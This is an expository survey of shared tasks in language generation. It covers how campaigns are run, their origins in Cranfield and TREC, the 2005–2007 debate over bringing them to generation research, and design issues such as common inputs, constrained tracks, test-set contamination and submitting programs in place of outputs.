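# Shared tasks in language generation: design, participation and influence on research

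## What a shared task is and how one is run

A shared task is an evaluation in which several teams build systems for the same published task and the organisers score them all on the same test material, which no team has seen beforehand. The method is common across language technology. Some campaigns date from the 1980s, and Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks*, counted 67 at three large conferences in 2020 alone. Shared tasks are also called challenges, evaluation campaigns or benchmarks, though "benchmark" more often means a fixed test set that anyone can use at any time. Researchers in language generation, the field that builds programs to write text, have run shared tasks every year since 2007 under the name Generation Challenges, and Belz and Gatt set up an online repository for the data from these tasks.

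### What language generation covers

In data-to-text generation, a program produces text from numbers, tables or database records. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (Gatt and Krahmer, 2017) gives the example of a small earthquake near Beverly Hills on 17 March 2014. The Los Angeles Times had a report out within three minutes because a program had put the seismic readings into a prepared template. Weather forecasts for offshore oil platforms are another example. In text-to-text generation, the program starts from existing text and translates, summarises, simplifies or paraphrases it. Vision-to-text programs start from an image or a video.

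Gatt and Krahmer reserve the unqualified term "language generation" for input that is not itself language, but they admit that the borders are blurred, because a program may extract opinions from reviews and then express them in entirely new sentences. The organisers of the field's own conference take the wider view. They invited all these kinds of work, including translation and summarisation, in their call for papers, *INLG 2026*, from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main learned society.

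A classic data-to-text system splits its work into six steps. Given a premature baby's heart-rate record, for example, the system selects which drops in heart rate to report, puts them in order, groups them into sentences, chooses the words, determines how to refer to each thing ("the baby", "she"), and produces grammatical sentences. The early steps depend heavily on the application, while the later ones are easier to study on their own and to reuse in other applications.

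A program that analyses text always starts from text, whereas a generation program may start from almost anything. Viethen and Dale (2007), in *Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, repeat a remark attributed to Yorick Wilks that understanding language is like counting from one to infinity, and generating it is like counting from infinity to one. They thought the variety of inputs was probably one of the main reasons the field still lacked shared tasks, since each researcher picked the input that suited their question.

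### The conditions

In a shared task, as Viethen and Dale define it, several independent teams develop systems for the same problem using common training data, then run them on the same unseen test data. In practice, it matters just as much that all the systems are evaluated in the same way and that a comparison of the results is published.

The need for independent teams is perhaps the least obvious of these, and one of Viethen and Dale's own experiments illustrates it. They asked people to describe one drawer in a four-by-four grid of coloured drawers, without using its number, so that an onlooker could pick it out. Viethen and Dale then programmed three published algorithms to do the same job. Of the 118 usable human descriptions, 103 did not relate the drawer to another one. One algorithm could reproduce 98 of these 103, and another 82. The third reproduced none of the human descriptions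 and produced ones like "the drawer above the drawer above the drawer above the pink drawer".

Here Viethen and Dale did everything themselves, and they acknowledge that knowing how the algorithms worked influenced how they represented the drawers. No team with a stake in the failed algorithm took part, though such a team might have adapted it to the grid or argued that a grid of drawers was a poor test of it.

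### One campaign from call to workshop

Suppose three researchers want to organise a shared task in which programs turn a day's readings from a river gauge into a two-sentence notice for people who live on the bank. To run it in an established series, they first have to have a proposal accepted. For SemEval, a yearly series on the analysis of meaning in text, ACL's *Second Call for SemEval Task Proposals 2027* requires a proposal of at most three pages, at least two organisers, and a plan for the data and the scoring. Outside experts review the plan and consider whether enough teams are likely to take part.

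The organisers then publish a description of the task and the training data. For the river task, the training data is 2,000 days of readings, each with a notice that a hydrologist wrote. These notices are reference texts, which are texts that people wrote or chose as examples of correct output. The organisers also provide a scoring program and a development set of 200 further days, on which teams can check their progress. Finally, they supply a baseline, a system that they run themselves for comparison. Here it is a plain template with slots for the water level and the trend. SemEval's chairs require baselines partly so that newcomers can start from working code.

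Three teams register. Team Alder trains an open language model on the 2,000 examples, Team Birch writes instructions for a commercial model, and Team Cedar codes rules by hand. They work on the development data for some weeks. Organisers differ in how much competition they encourage at this stage. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) describes a task on spotting propaganda techniques in news articles, in which teams could submit to the development set as often as they liked and follow everyone's results on a live leaderboard.

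The organisers then release the test set, which contains 150 new days of readings without notices. The teams have five days. A short window leaves little time to study the test inputs or correct outputs by hand. The propaganda task's organisers allowed a few days and gave no feedback on scores. They also staggered the release, because the input to one subtask would have revealed the answers to the other. A stricter method is to withhold the test set altogether. Teams in PAN, a series on forensic text analysis, submit software instead of outputs. Webis, a German research group, plans to do the same for a generation task it announced in October 2026. It will run each program offline on a virtual machine, so that the teams never have direct access to the test data.

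A submission, or run, is whatever a team hands in for scoring. Alder hands in two runs and names one of them its primary system; Birch and Cedar hand in one each. The organisers can score all four with an automatic metric, a program that compares each notice with the hydrologist's. Human readers cost more, so they check only the three primary systems and the baseline, 600 notices in all. The template baseline is the most accurate: 144 of its 150 notices contain no factual error, against 135 for Alder, 126 for Birch and 108 for Cedar. It is also the least readable, scoring 2.9 out of 5, while Birch leads with 4.4. Which system wins therefore depends on the ranking rule, which the organisers have to announce beforehand. Several respondents to Parra Escartín and colleagues' survey complained of organisers who had changed the metric in the middle of a task.

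After scoring, each team writes a system paper about what it built, and in many campaigns the teams review one another's papers. The organisers write the overview paper, also known as the findings paper, which covers the task, the systems and the results. A reader might learn there that Cedar, last on accuracy, had the only program that detected when a gauge had failed. Webis points out that a leaderboard hides this kind of insight. The campaign ends at a workshop. For Generation Challenges, ACL (2024) describes a session in which organisers present results, participants show posters, and other researchers propose future tasks.

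Shared tasks follow this order at different speeds. The table compares SemEval's timetable with two completed ones, taken from UniDive's *3rd call, training data ready*, which covers tasks on idioms and other multiword expressions, and PAN's *Shared Tasks*.

| Stage | SemEval-2027 | UniDive 2025–26 | PAN 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data out | 1 September 2026 | 1 October 2025 | 31 January 2026 |
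| Test phase | 10–31 January 2027 | 3–8 December 2025 | software due 7 May 2026 |
| System papers due | February 2027 | 5 January 2026 | 28 May 2026 |
| Workshop or conference | summer 2027 | 24–29 March 2026 | 21–24 September 2026 |

### Neighbours and borderline cases

A static benchmark is a test set with a scoring program that anyone can use at any time. It provides a common task, common data and one way of scoring. But the answers are often public, teams use it at different times over several years, and nobody is responsible for writing up the comparison. A standing leaderboard is a benchmark with a public ranking. Even if its answers are secret, it has no closing date, so a team can submit repeatedly and learn from each score.

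Public voting sites are less like shared tasks. Visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one. The votes can produce a ranking, but each visitor in effect sets a different task.

Prize competitions are the closest to shared tasks in form. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, also uses common data, hidden test answers and a deadline. But in *Sharing Is Caring*, Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues (2017) argue that the main goal of a shared task is to advance research, and that competition is a means of attracting participants. They would accept some unfairness between competitors if research gained by it, a position that is hard to take when the ranking decides who wins money. The two kinds of contest also differ in how well their systems are documented. In a sample of about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016, Nissim and colleagues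 found that only about 9% of teams had published no description of their system. Research tends to treat the two kinds separately. *Beyond Free-Form Generation* (2026), a study of how competitive systems are put together, analyses Kaggle entries separately from 76 shared-task systems sampled from 527 participant papers.

Suppose the organisers of the river task also run four well-known language models that nobody submitted. The campaign is still a shared task because the three teams are still taking part, and the extra systems are in effect more baselines. Their results are weaker evidence of what those models can do, because the organisers wrote the instructions, no team spent weeks improving them, and no system paper justifies the choices. If no team had registered, this would be a model comparison run by one group rather than a shared task.

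Organisers sometimes enter their own tasks. Nissim and colleagues found this in 5.8% of their sample, mostly in small tasks, with 3.5 teams on average against 12.1 elsewhere. The organisers' teams finished near the top, with an average rank of 0.08 on a scale where 0 is first place and 1 is last. Nissim and colleagues think the small number of teams may explain this, and would permit the practice if both the overview paper and the system paper declare it. Parra Escartín and colleagues worry about privileged access to the test set. Under the definition above, this worry is serious because the test material is not hidden from the people who made it. A careful reader will therefore treat an organiser's entry as another baseline, wherever it ranks.

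Some shared tasks keep accepting submissions after the official evaluation ends. The evaluation for a SemEval task on relations in scientific papers lasted one week in January 2018. Eight years later, the task's page on the competition website CodaLab, *SemEval-2018 task 7 Semantic Relation Extraction and Classification in Scientific Papers*, still gave the end date as "Never". The shared task is best seen as having ended in 2018 and left a benchmark behind. A team that submits today can read every system paper first and try as often as it likes, so its score does not belong in the original ranking. SemEval's chairs require organisers to keep the data available after the evaluation.

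Belz and Gatt's repository includes resources that could be used for a shared task, such as the weather-forecast dataset Prodigy-METEO. Nobody has ever run a competition on them, so they are also benchmarks.

### Where the method came from

Testing rival systems on the same material began with libraries. In the early 1950s librarians disagreed over new ways to index the large number of technical reports they were receiving. Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, argued that the rival claims needed an independent test, and obtained $28,000 from the US National Science Foundation to run one. In *The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages*, Cleverdon (1991) recalls that indexers catalogued 18,000 aeronautical papers under each of four systems, and searchers then used the catalogues to look for answers to 1,200 questions. Each question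 was based on one paper, and a search succeeded if it found that paper. All four systems succeeded between 74% and 82% of the time, and only one failure in twenty was related to the choice of system.

The crude rule for success was a response to an earlier comparison, in which two groups had each indexed some 15,000 documents and judged the results for themselves. When they met, they could not agree on which documents were relevant, and at the end of the second day they were still arguing about what the first question meant. To avoid such disputes, Cleverdon used a single evaluation for everyone.

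A second Cranfield experiment produced a smaller collection of 1,400 documents, with questions and relevance judgements, which other research groups reused for decades. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes how a researcher loads the documents, puts each question to the system, and scores the lists of documents it returns. Together these lists make up a "run", a term that shared tasks use in much the same way.

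Reusing test collections did not amount to comparing systems, though. In *Overview of the First Text Retrieval Conference (TREC-1)*, Harman complains that in some thirty years research groups had made no concerted effort to work on the same data with the same measures, and that the existing collections were far too small to resemble real use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched TREC in 1992 to remedy both problems. Harman writes that its importance was "not to show any system to be superior" but to allow comparison across more techniques than any one group would try.

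Twenty-five systems took part. Participants received about two gigabytes of documents, 50 training topics and 50 test topics. One of the two tasks simulated filtering a stream of incoming documents, and for that task they had to submit their queries before the test documents came out. Sanderson writes that Harman and her colleagues realized groups would gladly submit runs at their own expense if they got the collection free or at little cost. TREC's assessors then judged the pooled results for everyone.

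The first TREC let companies enter for evaluation only, in a "Category C" that allowed them to keep their algorithms secret. This fit poorly with TREC's stated purpose, because other researchers could see from the scores that a method worked without learning what the method was.

The Message Understanding Conference, on extracting information from text, worked in a similar way before TREC. TREC has lasted, and Language Log's *TREC* (2025) lists 11 tracks for that year's edition. Viethen and Dale report that by 2007 researchers in machine translation, document summarisation, question answering and word-sense disambiguation had taken up shared evaluation. Researchers working on generation in the narrower, data-to-text sense had not, and at their 2006 conference they argued over whether they should.

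## The dispute over bringing shared tasks to language generation

Until the mid-2000s, researchers in language generation mostly evaluated their systems in isolation. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, recalls that none of the 25 papers at the field's 1990 conference tested a hypothesis quantitatively. By 2000 many papers reported experiments, but the field had no standard way of running them. Belz and Reiter (2005), in *Evaluation in NLG*, noted that researchers using human evaluation tested one system or several versions of it, but never compared different systems built for the same domain.

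The dispute over shared tasks began in 2005. Belz and Dale (2006) recount in *Introduction to the INLG'06 Special Session on Sharing Data and Comparative Evaluation* that the subject took over several discussion groups at a workshop in Aberdeen that August, and that people debated it until they left for the airport. Nobody objected to comparing techniques directly. The "bulls", as Belz and Dale call them, wanted to set a task and see what happened, while the "bears" wanted the field to agree on a task and a data set first. Some bears feared that the field would otherwise end up with one task and one automatic metric, and lose interest in everything else. Belz and Dale, who came from opposite camps, organised a special session for both at the 2006 conference in Sydney.

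### The case for

In *Shared-task Evaluations in HLT*, Belz and Kilgarriff (2006) wrote that language generation was shrinking as a field because the best machine translation and summarisation systems no longer had a separate generation step. They added that the field attracted little funding and that its systems had almost no commercial use. Karen Spärck Jones had complained in 1981 that information retrieval researchers could not build on earlier work without an agreed framework for describing and evaluating systems. Belz and Kilgarriff thought generation had the same problem, and that shared tasks would help to solve it.

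Belz and Kilgarriff based their case on a list of 17 evaluation initiatives since 1987, but this evidence is more mixed than their conclusion. PARSEVAL, a measure for programs that analyse sentence structure, had no event or committee behind it, so when researchers stopped accepting the measure, nobody was in a position to organise a replacement. A 1994 project called SEMEVAL, older than the present series of that name, never got going because people with different theories could not agree. Machine translation was the great success on the list, but Belz and Kilgarriff credit its revival to methods that learn from large collections of text. The list shows that campaigns and growth often occurred together, but not that one caused the other. It better supports their practical advice to begin with a simple task that many researchers recognise as their own, add harder ones later, and have a committee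 that can change the rules.

Reiter and Belz (2006), in *GENEVAL*, wanted shared tasks for a different reason, to test a quicker way of evaluating generated texts. A large study of whether the texts help their readers could last more than a year and cost over $100,000, while comparing them with reference texts took days. The comparison was worth using only if its results helped predict those of reader studies, so researchers had to evaluate the same systems both ways and correlate the results.

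Each system supplies one data point for such a correlation, so the number of systems matters. A correlation coefficient has to exceed about 0.88 with five systems, or about 0.42 with 22 independent systems, to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. An earlier study by Belz and Reiter used five systems, all of which wrote wind forecasts, to test metrics such as BLEU, which scores a text by the short word sequences it shares with reference texts. These metrics worked reasonably well for comparing statistical systems with one another, but less well for comparing them with systems built on hand-coded knowledge.

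In a shared task, other teams would build the systems. Reiter and Belz planned to collect 3,000 weather statements, 1,000 summaries of statistics and 200 nurses' reports on babies in intensive care, each with the data it was based on. They would then evaluate the systems' texts with metrics, readers' preferences and practical tests. For the nurses' reports, medical staff could read a text and choose a treatment, and the evaluators would mark the choice. Ranking the systems was almost a by-product of this plan, but several objections to shared tasks were about trusting a ranking.

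### No single right output

Scott and Moore (2006), in *An NLG evaluation competition?*, agreed that generation had made little impact and that evaluation was difficult, but gave eight reasons for thinking a competition might damage the field. Sceptics and supporters discussed these reasons in 15 position papers for a workshop in April 2007. Dale and White (2007) published the papers as *Workshop on Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*.

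Two of the eight reasons concern the yardstick: the lack of a gold standard, meaning a correct answer for every system to aim at, and the variety of purposes that generation systems serve. Together, and with a point that Walker made explicit in 2007, they form one argument:

1. A competition is meaningful only if one criterion of success applies to every entrant.
2. Such a criterion requires a defined input and a fully specified correct output.
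3. In generation, many different texts can express the same content acceptably, and which of them is best depends on what the reader needs the text for.
4. Organisers must therefore either do without a criterion or constrain the task until it is pointless.

Good evidence supports the third premise. McDonald collected three wordings of a BBC website news item about Apple's profits rising on iPod sales. The headline, the summary and the opening of the article were worded differently because each had a different purpose. Walker had two people rate ten versions of a restaurant recommendation, all expressing the same facts. One version got 1 from one judge and 4 from the other, and another got 2 and 5.

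The objection that one input can have many good outputs counts against scoring by similarity to a single reference text, but much less against shared tasks themselves. Walker proposed data sets with many human-rated outputs for each input, and automatic metrics trained on those ratings. Viethen proposed something similar for descriptions of objects, but conceded that a good description could still score badly if nobody in the corpus had used it. Human judges can also rate outputs directly, without a reference text. Reiter, who supported shared tasks in 2006, now argues that comparing a system's output with a human-written text makes little sense if the system may write better than people do.

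Purpose is harder to deal with. Reiter's position paper, which favoured going ahead with a shared task, acknowledged that texts useful for one task may not be useful for another. Byron, Koller and colleagues proposed building a purpose into the task. A person would follow the system's written instructions through a simulated 3D world, and the organisers would record whether and how quickly the person completed the mission. This gives every entrant the same clear criterion, but the result holds only for guiding people through virtual rooms.

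### No agreed input

Another of Scott and Moore's reasons was the variety of inputs, which Viethen and Dale thought had probably held back shared tasks in generation. Scott and Moore argued that even the most promising component, realisation, had no standard input. Realisation turns a specification into a grammatical sentence. Some researchers thought the specification should include information structure, which marks what is new or emphasised in a sentence. Others had no earlier component that could supply it, or no place for it in their theory. Scott and Moore concluded that any input the field agreed on would limit the theories researchers could test, and they listed this as a separate reason under the heading "Stifling science".

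Belz and Kilgarriff took the danger seriously because it had caused the 1994 SEMEVAL to fail. They proposed using naturally occurring inputs and outputs, such as sensor readings and the reports people write from them, and letting each team use its own intermediate representation. Supporters of shared tasks added that the representations used in language understanding were just as much a matter of convention. McDonald suggested giving teams existing texts to analyse and then rewrite.

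Natural inputs make it harder to evaluate language generation on its own. In their 2007 version, Scott and Moore gave the example of stock-market reports written from raw prices. Some researchers would say that finding the important price movements was not part of generation, yet it would surely affect the quality of the report, so a team could win through better data analysis. Belz, on the other side of the dispute, similarly argued that results for a whole application would not carry over to other applications, and preferred to start with widely shared subtasks. Mellish and Scott also wanted to evaluate components, because the best complete systems might rely on tricks that worked for only one task. But a component task needs an agreed input, and natural data was meant to avoid the need for one. Organisers therefore have to choose between a task that anyone can enter and one that measures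 language generation in particular.

### Misleading metrics and a narrower field

Scott and Moore drew their warning about metrics from machine translation. For three or four years, they wrote, researchers there had only to report a higher BLEU score to claim progress. Then several papers found that BLEU agreed poorly with human judges in identifying high-quality texts. The warning caused little dispute. Belz and Kilgarriff thought existing metrics unlikely to suit generation and wanted human evaluation for the time being, and Reiter and Belz made the reliability of metrics the main object of study.

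The disagreement was over what would happen once a campaign became popular. McCoy gave the fullest account of the risk. A campaign has many outputs to score, so its organisers choose a fast automatic metric, and fast metrics favour shallow methods. If the campaign succeeds, reviewers start to judge all work in the area by its metric, and researchers who take another approach struggle to publish. McCoy gave the example of summarisation, where systems that copied whole sentences scored better than systems that tried to write new ones. Di Eugenio's workshop slides, *Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation for NLG*, divide researchers into haves and have-nots, according to whether they take part. Green feared less support for research on deciding what to say, and on combining text with speech, gesture or graphics. Viethen feared that the few people working on descriptions of objects would compete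 for small percentage gains and neglect many other questions.

Reiter favoured trying shared tasks, but he also reported a worrying example. Colleagues in information retrieval had suggested that TREC kept academics away from web search in the 1990s, because methods such as Google's PageRank were of no use in its tasks. This is hearsay about one field, and it is impossible to know what would have happened without TREC. Still, a similar mistake would have done more harm in language generation, a field whose international conferences drew about 50 people.

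Belz replied that the risks were small, because a task that fails to inspire people "tends to quietly go away". This didn't address McCoy's worry, which was about successful tasks. Reiter gave a better answer, proposing one-off exercises instead of a yearly event, and several evaluation methods so that it would be harder to say who had won.

### Interchangeable parts and money

Scott and Moore's "plug-and-play" objection drew on Communicator, a US defence programme on spoken dialogue. The programme was supposed to let researchers test one component inside a complete system built by others. It standardised how components sent messages but did not specify the interfaces between them, so the parts never became interchangeable. The programme evaluated nine systems on the same task, but Scott and Moore thought many people would say the field had learned almost nothing from this.

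Belz and Kilgarriff pointed to a more encouraging example, TC-STAR, a European speech-translation campaign whose participants did exchange modules. They suggested that organisers give the intermediate representations of the best systems in one round to everyone in the next, so that a standard might emerge. Scott and Moore preferred to begin with RAGS, a language for describing what generation components pass to one another, and to train researchers better in human experiments. However, RAGS was not a strong argument for agreeing on a standard first. Mellish and Scott, who had both worked on it, admitted that it was incomplete and hard to use, and that there was less agreement about the modules of a generation system than the project's members had expected.

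The remaining reason was money. Campaigns such as TREC had millions of dollars in funding, and Scott and Moore asked who would pay for one in generation, and why. Supporters of shared tasks pointed to CoNLL and SENSEVAL, two series that volunteers ran cheaply, and thought funding was essential only for creating data. Di Eugenio had seen a volunteer effort stall in the mid-1990s, when a group held three well-attended workshops to agree on labels for dialogue, then stopped because it had no money to pay people to try the labels out. Its work still became the starting point for several later labelling schemes.

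Paris, Colineau and Wilkinson (2006), in *Evaluations of NLG Systems*, argued that systems can be compared without a common task, using common dimensions such as the cost of building a system, moving it to a new domain and keeping it up to date. A prospective buyer would want to know these things, and a ranking on one test set omits them. But the costs of systems that do different jobs cannot show which technique produces better text, which is the comparison Belz and Kilgarriff found missing.

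### The Arlington workshop

In April 2007 the US National Science Foundation funded a two-day workshop in Arlington, Virginia. Twenty-five people attended, among them Scott, Moore, Reiter and Belz. About half the position papers were cautious, and the rest made specific proposals, including the virtual world, question generation and a shared data set of restaurant-style recommendations.

Dale and White report in *Shared Tasks and Comparative Evaluation in Natural Language Generation* that the organisers polled the audience three times on the first day, asking people to rate anonymously, from 1 to 10, whether a shared task would be a good idea. Opinion was split about evenly in the morning. Support dipped slightly after the cautious papers, and by the evening the split was much as before, although some people said they had changed their minds.

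Dale and White then assumed that the supporters would go ahead anyway, and that the sceptics were the best people to tell them what to look out for. They divided the participants into four working groups. One group, Scott, McCoy, Green, McDonald and Paris, wrote a checklist on which anyone planning an evaluation would state its purpose, scope, context, method, outcome and cost. They warned that evaluating texts apart from any real use would have little value. Another group considered tasks that start from text, such as simplification and question generation. A third, which Moore joined, worked on the virtual world.

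The fourth group, Belz, Gatt, Reiter and Viethen, chose referring expressions, the descriptions that let a reader pick out one object among several. Researchers agreed more on this task than on any other in generation, and suitable data already existed. To partly address the fear that shared tasks would narrow research, the group proposed an open category in which people could use the data for any purpose without competing. It also adopted Reiter and Belz's aim of testing the evaluation methods along with the systems.

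### The founding of the Generation Challenges

The referring-expression group ran a pilot that summer in which systems had to choose which properties of an object to mention. Belz, Gatt and colleagues report in *The Attribute Selection for Generation of Referring Expressions Challenge* that six teams submitted 22 systems. Reiter had earlier said that a worthwhile exercise needed at least about six participants.

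A larger round on referring expressions followed in 2008. That April, in *Generation Challenges 2009*, Belz (2008) announced an umbrella event for all shared tasks in generation. Anyone could in principle run a task, and each team of organisers would handle its own evaluation. This was close to what supporters of shared tasks had imagined, with many tasks side by side, but it also became the yearly event that Reiter had thought would be a mistake. The 2009 round had four tasks, including one set in a virtual world, which Moore helped organise.

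### Which objections could be tested

Several of the objections implied predictions, and the first few rounds provided some evidence on them. The table draws on Reiter's retrospective, the workshop report, and Belz and Gatt's (2009) preface to *Generation Challenges 2009*.

| Objection | Prediction | Evidence by 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed input | Too few teams will enter | Six teams in the pilot; eight registered for each of two 2009 tasks, but only two were sure of finishing on time |
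| Misleading metrics | The field will come to rely on one automatic score | Generation researchers insisted on human evaluation, which had become unusual elsewhere in language technology |
| Narrower research | The set tasks will crowd out other work | Three of the four 2009 tasks concerned referring expressions; the open track drew one submission |
| No funder | Campaigns will stall without large grants | Existing grants covered the pilot's human evaluation; a UK research council then funded the 2009 round and a research fellow |

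The sceptics were wrong to predict that an automatic metric would take over, at least in these years. Both sides were partly right about money, since the pilot was cheap but the organisers soon wanted a grant. The evidence on whether shared tasks narrowed research is weak, because it shows which tasks the organisers offered but not what researchers would have studied without them.

Testing another prediction, that metrics disagree with people, required campaigns that used both to evaluate the same systems. The pilot did this, and its organisers saw some sign that the descriptions closest to human ones were not always the best for readers. The plug-and-play objection could also be tested by checking whether teams reused one another's components.

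Neither high participation nor a strong correlation between evaluation methods within a single task could show that systems were fit for purpose, because a ranking obtained for one kind of reader might not hold for another. Organisers could test this only by adding tasks with different readers and purposes and checking whether the same systems still ranked highest.

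## Designing the common task and test set

Before any team registers, the organisers of a shared task decide what input every system will receive and which texts it will be tested on. Both choices limit what the final ranking can show. The Surface Realisation tasks, which ran in 2011 and from 2018 to 2020, provide good evidence on Scott and Moore's warning about agreed inputs.

### Agreeing on an input

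By 2009 several research groups were testing realisation programs, or realisers, on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal text with hand-marked grammatical structure. They gave the program part of a sentence's annotation and measured how closely its output matched the original sentence. The groups cited one another's BLEU scores, but Belz (2010) explained in *New Shared Task in Surface Realisation from a Common-ground Input Representation* that nobody could conclude anything from comparing them, because each realiser started from a different input. Some inputs kept most of the syntax, which left the program little to work out, while others were closer to a statement of meaning.

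Reviewers for a 2009 conference argued heatedly over these scores, and a working group then set out to design an input that every realiser could use. Belz, White and colleagues (2011) explain in *The First Surface Realisation Shared Task* that the group ended up designing two inputs so that more teams could enter.

For the sentence "The board said that it plans to sell two mills", a system in the shallow track received every word in its dictionary form, with its part of speech and features such as "past" or "plural". Labelled links connected the words, for example "say" to its subject "board", but the input did not give their order. The system had to order and inflect the words. It also had to work out that "it" requires "plans", because the organisers had removed the distinction between "plan" and "plans" from the tags. In the deep track, the input also lacked parts of speech, commas and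 the words "that" and "to", and most links showed who did what to whom. A deep system therefore had to choose between "said that it plans" and "said it plans", both of which are good English.

Five teams entered six systems. The best shallow system, from Stuttgart and its partners, reached a BLEU score of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match, and the same team's deep system reached 0.79. The four best systems were statistical and used no existing grammar. The other two relied on a grammar. A team in Madrid had written its grammar by hand and scored 0.24, and a team at Ohio State had extracted its grammar from the treebank and scored 0.36. Both teams reported unexpected trouble converting the common input into the form their grammar required. The Madrid team concluded that its score was mostly "a measure of the coverage achieved by the input conversion process".

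These teams had a part in the design. White, one of the main organisers, worked at Ohio State, and the working group had members from at least four of the five teams' institutions. Even so, the input suited programs that could learn from any input and handicapped those with a built-in theory of grammar, much as Scott and Moore had feared. The ranking shows which system did best from this input, but it is weak evidence on whether grammars are worth having, since only the teams with grammars had to do a difficult conversion. Belz and colleagues noted that a paraphrasing task would avoid the problem, because each team could represent the text as it liked, but it would then be hard to separate a system's skill in writing from its skill in interpreting the original.

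When the surface realisation task returned in 2018, the organisers built the inputs from Universal Dependencies, an annotation scheme that applies the same labels to many languages. The shallow track covered ten languages, from Arabic to Russian, and the deep track covered English, French and Spanish. Later rounds kept a similar design. Mille, Wanner and colleagues list eleven languages for 2020, with full or partial dependency structures as input (*surface_realisation_st_2020*).

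The common scheme made a multilingual task feasible because linguists had already annotated the sentences for other purposes. But Mille, Belz and colleagues (2018), in *Underspecified Universal Dependency Structures as Inputs for Multilingual Surface Realisation*, asked whether annotations made for language understanding supply enough information of the right kind for generation. This is a reasonable concern because annotators describe sentences that already exist, whereas a program reporting on a river gauge has no sentence to start from. Another component would have to produce the tree, and a high score on treebank inputs is weak evidence of how well the realiser would handle that component's mistakes.

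### What a track holds constant

Organisers can divide a task by the resources teams may use, as well as by its input, as the shallow and deep tracks did. WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, has run a yearly translation task since 2006 and has long had a constrained track. In 2024 the organisers still specified which training data and pretrained models constrained teams could use. Under the WMT (2025) rules, these teams could instead train on any public data and start from any public model with fewer than 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), but they had to release the finished model. Unconstrained teams had no such limits, and their systems competed with all entries, while constrained systems competed only with one another.

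Under the WMT (2026) rules, a team that combines several models must count their total size against the limit, but it may use a larger model at an intermediate stage, for example to train a smaller one.

A constrained track of this kind measures what a team can achieve with a modest model that others can inspect and reuse. The top constrained system of 2025 was a 7-billion-parameter model from the Hunyuan family, and a year later the organisers were recommending it to newcomers, with a tutorial. But the ranking cannot show which training method works best, because the teams started from different base models, most often Qwen, EuroLLM or Gemma, and prepared their data in different ways (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

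Organisers who want to isolate the effect of a method need a stricter rule. *Findings of the WMT 2026 Shared Task on Model Compression* (Gowda, Gaido et al., 2026) describes a task in which teams shrink a language model while trying to preserve its translation quality. Every constrained team had to start from the same model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, which takes up 22.7 gibibytes. One team removed the parts that text translation does not need and stored most of the rest at four bits per number. This cut the model to 6.6 gibibytes, and its estimated quality on Czech–German was 56.1, against 56.3 for the original. Two teams that replaced the model's large matrices with simpler factors scored between 24 and 32. Since all these teams started from the same model, the gap must come from the compression and any retraining that followed.

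One team, Pare4Bit, entered both tracks, so its results show the effect of the rule. On English–Egyptian Arabic, its constrained system, a compressed Gemma 3, scored 60.1, compared with 61.5 for the uncompressed model. In the unconstrained track, where the team could choose its own model, it entered a ready-made four-bit version of the newer Gemma 4 12B, which scored 68.2. This was 6.7 points above the uncompressed Gemma 3, a much larger change than the 1.4 points lost by compressing it.

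| Track | The same for every team | Left to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Surface Realisation 2011, shallow or deep | The input structure | Method, and conversion of the input |
| WMT translation 2025, constrained | A size limit and a duty to release the model | Base model, data, method |
| WMT translation 2025, unconstrained | Only the task and the test texts | Everything else |
| WMT compression 2026, constrained | Base model, hardware, pool of public data | Compression method, retraining |
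| WMT compression 2026, unconstrained | Hardware and a size limit | Base model, data, method |

### Text that no system has seen

A test measures how well a system handles new material only if the test material is new to that system. Leakage occurs when test material, or something close to it, is in the data the system learned from. Test material can also be partly new, with new wording but a familiar subject. For this reason, the organisers of WebNLG, a task on turning database facts into sentences, tested systems both on subject categories from the training data and on others.

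In 2011 organisers could rely largely on convention to keep test data out of training. The larger Surface Realisation test set was Section 23 of the Penn Treebank, which researchers had had for years but by custom did not train on. Convention is much weaker protection now that teams start from language models trained on huge amounts of web text. That text may include the test sets of past shared tasks, a problem known as contamination, and a team that downloads a trained model usually cannot find out whether it does.

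WMT's main defence against memorisation is to collect new text every year. For 2025 the organisers gathered news from February of that year, conversations from the social network Mastodon from March and April, and an amateur story posted online in April. They then paid professional agencies to translate everything. The new translations matter more than the new originals, because a model trained on a news article gains a little familiarity with it but cannot have memorised a translation that did not yet exist. Some of the originals were old, however. The Japanese literary texts were two stories from 1938 and 1942, which the organisers chose partly because a digital archive had only recently published them, but a model could have been trained on an earlier edition.

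Organisers publish each test set after the campaign, so it can serve as an unseen test only once. Later participants can legitimately use it as development data, which would have been cheating during the campaign itself. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the University of Amsterdam team used 398 texts from the 2025 test set, with the human scores for their translations, to choose the model that would pick the best of the team's candidate translations in 2026.

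Organisers can also cause leakage by reorganising their data. The Universal Dependencies project supplied the data for shared tasks in 2017 and 2018 on parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure. The organisers later ran the 2017 parsers on the 2018 test set. In Universal Dependencies' *Results* they warn that some old training sentences might now be test sentences, which would inflate the old parsers' scores. Improved annotation could lower those scores, because the parsers had learned the earlier labels.

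Even new text can be unsuitable for a test set if it is a translation. For an English–Czech test, organisers could use the English translation of a Czech article as the source text and the original article as a ready-made reference. But translated English, which researchers call "translationese", tends to be simpler than other English and to follow the structure of the Czech. It is easier to translate back into Czech than text originally written in English, so a system's score on it may not carry over to ordinary text. Kocmi and colleagues consider it crucial to avoid translationese in the source texts, and for every language pair in 2025 they used texts originally written in the source language.

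### Submitting the program

Teams can misuse even fresh text once they have it, so PAN collects programs instead of outputs. PAN uses TIRA, a platform developed by the Webis group, to automate the procedure. Each team installs its software on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on the platform's servers. For a test run, the platform disconnects the machine from the internet, gives the program access to the test data and stores the output where the team cannot read it. The organisers then score the output and decide what feedback the team gets.

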